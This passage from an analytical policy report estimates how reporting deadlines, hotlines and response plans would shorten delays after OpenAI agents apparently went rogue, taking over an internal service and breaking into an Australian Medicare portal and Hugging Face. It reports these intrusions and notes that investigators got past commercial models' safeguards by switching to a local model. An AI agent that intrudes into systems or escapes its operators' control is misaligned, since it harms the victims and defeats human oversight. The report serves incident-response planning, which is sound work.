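Stage *c* is missing because OpenAI wrote to the foreign agency without going through a government. Stage *f* is missing because Australia could switch off its own portal without anyone else's agreement.

Many reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, give the delay before the email as 84 days. That count seems to run from an American date, 18 June, to an Australian one, 10 September. Measured in a single time zone, the delay is just under 83 days. The date of discovery also depends on the time zone. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) gives it as 11 August, but 11 August in California lasted until the afternoon of 12 August in Sydney.

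With the August date known, the effect of a reporting deadline is easy to work out:

29 − 15 = 14 days saved by a 15-day rule

29 − 3 = 26 days saved by a 72-hour rule

This assumes the rule covers the event, but the American state laws generally would not, since nobody was hurt. It also assumes the 72 hours start when the security team records the incident. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If the 72 hours had started only once OpenAI felt it understood the facts, the rule might not have saved any time.

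Kwon no longer defends the wait. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he told the hearing on 6 October it was "better to inform, even with partial information". Since the Medicare case, OpenAI has also told the state government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, 27 days faster than in that case. Kwon credited new real-time monitoring, according to Infobae. No new law had forced the change, but OpenAI was under intense public pressure by then, and a less prominent company might not have moved so quickly.

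### What a hotline would have changed in Australia

Making contact accounted for a small part of the delay. OpenAI's email arrived in the middle of the night at an address for tip-offs from the public. Tom's Hardware reports that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. A line with someone on duty would have saved the 35.5 hours.

A hotline might also have sped up the checking. OpenAI offered in its email to brief the agency's security staff and send evidence. The agency spent the next few days confirming the flaw with its own testers, and a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco was set for 22 September, a week after the portal had gone offline. If a technician had been able to ask questions on the first night, the 5.6 days between the email and the shutdown might have shrunk to a few hours. A hotline could therefore have saved at most 5.6 days, much less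 than the 26 days a reporting deadline could have saved.

A response plan would also have saved most of the same 5.6 days. If the agency's rule had been to disconnect a suspect portal before checking the report, staff could have switched it off on 11 September, just over four days sooner. Disconnecting a site that publishes statistics would have caused little disruption, but the rule would be much harder to follow for a system that hospitals use to treat patients, especially when the report might be a hoax.

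The plan could also have listed whom to tell. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI's email, and the national AI Safety Institute heard the same day, after a staff member in a minister's office texted to ask whether anyone had involved it. Telling these offices sooner would not have closed the flaw, since the portal was already offline, but it could have mattered a lot if other governments had needed warning about the same agent.

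A warning in August might not have prevented any further harm by OpenAI's agent, since OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept its access to the portal. But the flaw stayed open for almost 89 days, and a criminal could have found it too.

### Why discovery is so hard to shorten

A hotline or a reporting deadline would not have helped OpenAI discover what its agent had done on 19 June. The company found out while reviewing old training records after the Hugging Face attack, so Australia learned of its own break-in partly because of that attack. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the break-in might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

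If OpenAI had reviewed its agents' activity every week and recognised the intrusion at the first opportunity, discovery would have taken at most seven days. That would have saved at least 47 days, more than any arrangement between governments would have saved. Weekly reviews would also have been expensive. Information Age reported that, the week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 specialised chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

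A reporting duty can discourage monitoring as easily as encourage it, so rules that require monitoring would be more reliable. But those rules would regulate companies' daily work, which governments may find harder to agree on than a reporting form and a phone number.

### An intrusion that looks like a foreign attack

Hugging Face reported its intrusion to law enforcement, and both companies were American. Suppose instead that the victim is a Chinese platform and officials in Beijing suspect the US government. They plan to retaliate seven days after the platform discloses the attack unless they get a convincing explanation.

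OpenAI found the connection four days after Hugging Face's disclosure. The other times in this example are invented. The company takes three days to tell Washington, Washington takes two to decide whether to tell Beijing, reaching the right person takes 12 hours, and comparing the evidence takes another 12. Beijing then has its explanation after

4 + 3 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 10 days

This is three days too late. The table shows what some of the arrangements would change. The hotline would put technicians in touch within minutes and let them finish checking in four hours.

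| Arrangement in place | Beijing has its explanation after | In time? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | No |
| Hotline between technicians | 9.2 days | No |
| Company must tell Washington within 24 hours | 8 days | No |
| Washington must tell Beijing within 24 hours | 9 days | No |
| Both duties | 7 days | Barely, if at all |
| Both duties and the hotline | 6.2 days | Yes |

Each arrangement alone saves between 20 hours and two days, but none of them alone prevents the retaliation. Ranking them by hours saved can be misleading when there is a deadline. The hotline ranks last, but without it the two duties would not get the explanation to Beijing with any time to spare.

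The savings also depend on companies waiting for governments to pass on the information. If the American company called the Chinese platform directly, as OpenAI called Hugging Face, the platform's engineers could have the explanation on the fourth day, while lawyers in Washington were still reviewing the file. The duties would then save the engineers no time. Beijing might still want confirmation from the US government, because the company could be covering for it.

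When two tasks run side by side, the slower one determines the delay. Suppose legal review takes three days and technical checks take two. Doing the technical checks in an hour would save no time. Cutting the legal review to one day would save only one day, because the technical checks would still take two.

The victim can also speed up its own investigation. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and estimated that this took hours rather than the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack data, so it switched to a model it could run on its own machines. It advises others to have such a model vetted and ready in advance. AI companies could also agree beforehand to lift those blocks for verified investigators, which might shorten the checking more than a phone line between ministries would.

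### When a quick answer makes things worse

If Beijing had used the incident channel on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, to ask whether an American company was responsible, Washington could honestly have answered that it knew of no American involvement. OpenAI was contacting Hugging Face as a customer that day and had not yet connected the attack to its own agents. Even with both duties and the hotline in place, the correction would have reached Beijing about five days later, and the first answer would then have looked like a lie.

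A fast answer would have done less damage if it had claimed less, such as "no company has reported anything yet, and we have asked them to check". The official who asked would have found that less satisfying, but it would have remained true when the facts changed.

Mistaken warnings can also waste time. Suppose a company has a first guess about the cause, and there is a probability *w* that the guess is wrong. Sending it now saves three days of waiting if it is right. If it is wrong, the victim's investigators follow the wrong trail for five days. With these invented figures, sending it saves time on average when

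3(1 − *w*) > 5*w*, or *w* < 37.5%

So a company that is wrong half the time should check a little longer before naming a cause. But if the alternative is to wait 26 more days, as in the Medicare case, then sending saves time when

26(1 − *w*) > 5*w*, or *w* < 84%

The risk of error is a good reason to wait a few hours or days, but not a month. A company can also avoid much of that risk by reporting what it has seen, such as the times and the systems involved, without naming a cause.

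### A false nuclear warning

For nuclear weapons, time saved is best measured in minutes. In the earlier example of a false alarm about missiles 30 minutes away, the president hears of it at minute 12 and must decide by minute 22, because crews need the last eight minutes to carry out an order.

A duty to report within 24 hours saves no time here. A hotline could help, but only if the answer comes quickly. Washington and Moscow needed an hour for their first exchange in the Six-Day War, which would be far too long in this case.

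Suppose that today it takes 12 minutes to ask the other side whether it has launched anything and to get an answer.

| When the question goes out | When the answer arrives | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 2, as soon as the alarm sounds | Minute 14 | 8 minutes |
| Minute 12, after the president's briefing | Minute 24 | None; the answer is 2 minutes late |

The line is equally fast in both rows. The ten-minute difference comes from a rule that lets the duty officer ask the question while colleagues are still checking the radar. If the missiles were only 15 minutes away, the president would have to decide by minute 7, and even the early call would be too slow.

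A specific explanation is more useful than a bare denial because officers can compare it with what they see. The other side might say, for example, that it fired a research rocket from a named site at a named time.

Advance notices of missile launches avoid part of this problem because they arrive before the alarm. Russia's notice to the United States in November 2024 came 30 minutes ahead of the launch. With such a notice, officers might identify a missile in one minute instead of six, which would give the president five more minutes. But notices don't help when sunlight on clouds sets off the alarm, because there is no launch to announce. They also have to reach the people watching the screens. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible attack. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the announcement had not reached them.

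The promise to keep humans in control of launch decisions saves no time in any of these versions.

### The estimates side by side

The table below gives a range for the time each arrangement would save. "Observed" means that somebody lost this much time at a stage the arrangement is meant to shorten. "Legal deadline" means an observed delay minus the time a law would allow. The other ranges are assumptions, some guided by a real case.

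| Arrangement | Stage | Possible saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's duty to report | *b* | 14 to 26 days | Legal deadline: 15 days or 72 hours, against OpenAI's 29 days |
| State's duty to warn | *c* | 0 to 3 days | Assumed: the Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl accident after almost 68 hours |
| Hotline, someone on duty | *d* | 12 to 36 hours | Observed: the American ambassador's call to Beijing in 2001 and OpenAI's email in 2026 |
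| Hotline, technicians on duty | *e* | 0 to 4 days | Assumed: the checks at Services Australia took about four days |
| Response plan | *f* | 0 to 20 hours | Assumed: the example of copies on rented servers, where officials had three questions to settle |
| Response plan | *g* | 0 to 4 days | Assumed: the Medicare portal stayed online during the checks |
| If-then commitment | *g* | 0 to 5 days | Assumed: OpenAI stopped all work on the main model involved on 25 July, five days after finding the connection |
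| Red line | *c*, *f* | Minutes to hours | Assumed, with no real case to go by |
| Advance launch notice | *e* | 0 to 5 minutes | Assumed |
| Permission to call at once | *d* | 10 minutes | Assumed |

The savings in the column should not be added together, because the delays come from different incidents and some of the savings count the same days twice. In the Medicare case, technicians on a hotline could have finished checking four days sooner, and a plan to disconnect the portal first would have allowed the shutdown to go ahead without waiting for the checks. Either arrangement would have removed the same four-day delay, so having both would still have saved only four days.

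The row for if-then commitments probably understates their value. On 5 July OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken over an internal service, and the company restarted its tests two days later. If a rule had kept such tests stopped until someone worked out what the agents were doing, the attack on Hugging Face might never have happened. This judgement is made in hindsight, though OpenAI also concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

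### How stable is the ranking?

The 72-hour duty would save by far the most time in the Medicare case. The next table shows how the results change when one assumption is varied at a time. The hotline column includes only time saved in making contact. Under the response plan, the portal goes offline as soon as someone reads the email.

| Assumption | 72-hour duty | Hotline | Response plan |
|---|---|---|---|
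| The case as it happened | 26 days | 1.5 days | 4.2 days |
| The law covers only one such incident in four | 6.5 days on average | 1.5 days | 4.2 days |
| The company reports within two days anyway | 0 | 1.5 days | 4.2 days |
| The clock starts only when the company has finished investigating | Possibly 0 | 1.5 days | 4.2 days |
| The agency already watches its inbox day and night | 26 days | 0 | 4.2 days |

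The duty saves more time than the response plan as long as the law covers at least one such incident in six. It saves more than the hotline even if the law covers only one in 17. A deadline can therefore be worthwhile even if legislators define "incident" imperfectly.

The third row casts more doubt on the ranking because what it describes has already happened once, in New South Wales. If OpenAI and its competitors keep reporting within two days, a 72-hour rule will mainly affect companies that are slower or less honest. Most of the remaining delay would then be within governments, which can shorten it by staffing an inbox and deciding in advance who may switch off a portal.

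A hotline ranks higher when the two governments distrust each other, because a company may hesitate to write directly to a foreign agency and the agency may not believe it. But distrust also makes the hotline less reliable. If Beijing answered half the calls, a hotline that saves 36 hours when it works would save 18 on average. The unanswered calls would probably cluster in the worst crises, so the average saving would be smaller in those.

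Australia will have to choose among these assumptions when it writes its law. Its government has promised to make AI companies report at once when a model acts outside their control, but Infobae notes that the announcement sets no deadline and doesn't define such an event. In the Medicare case, such a law could have saved all 29 days of OpenAI's reporting delay or none of them, depending on what "at once" means and when the reporting period starts.
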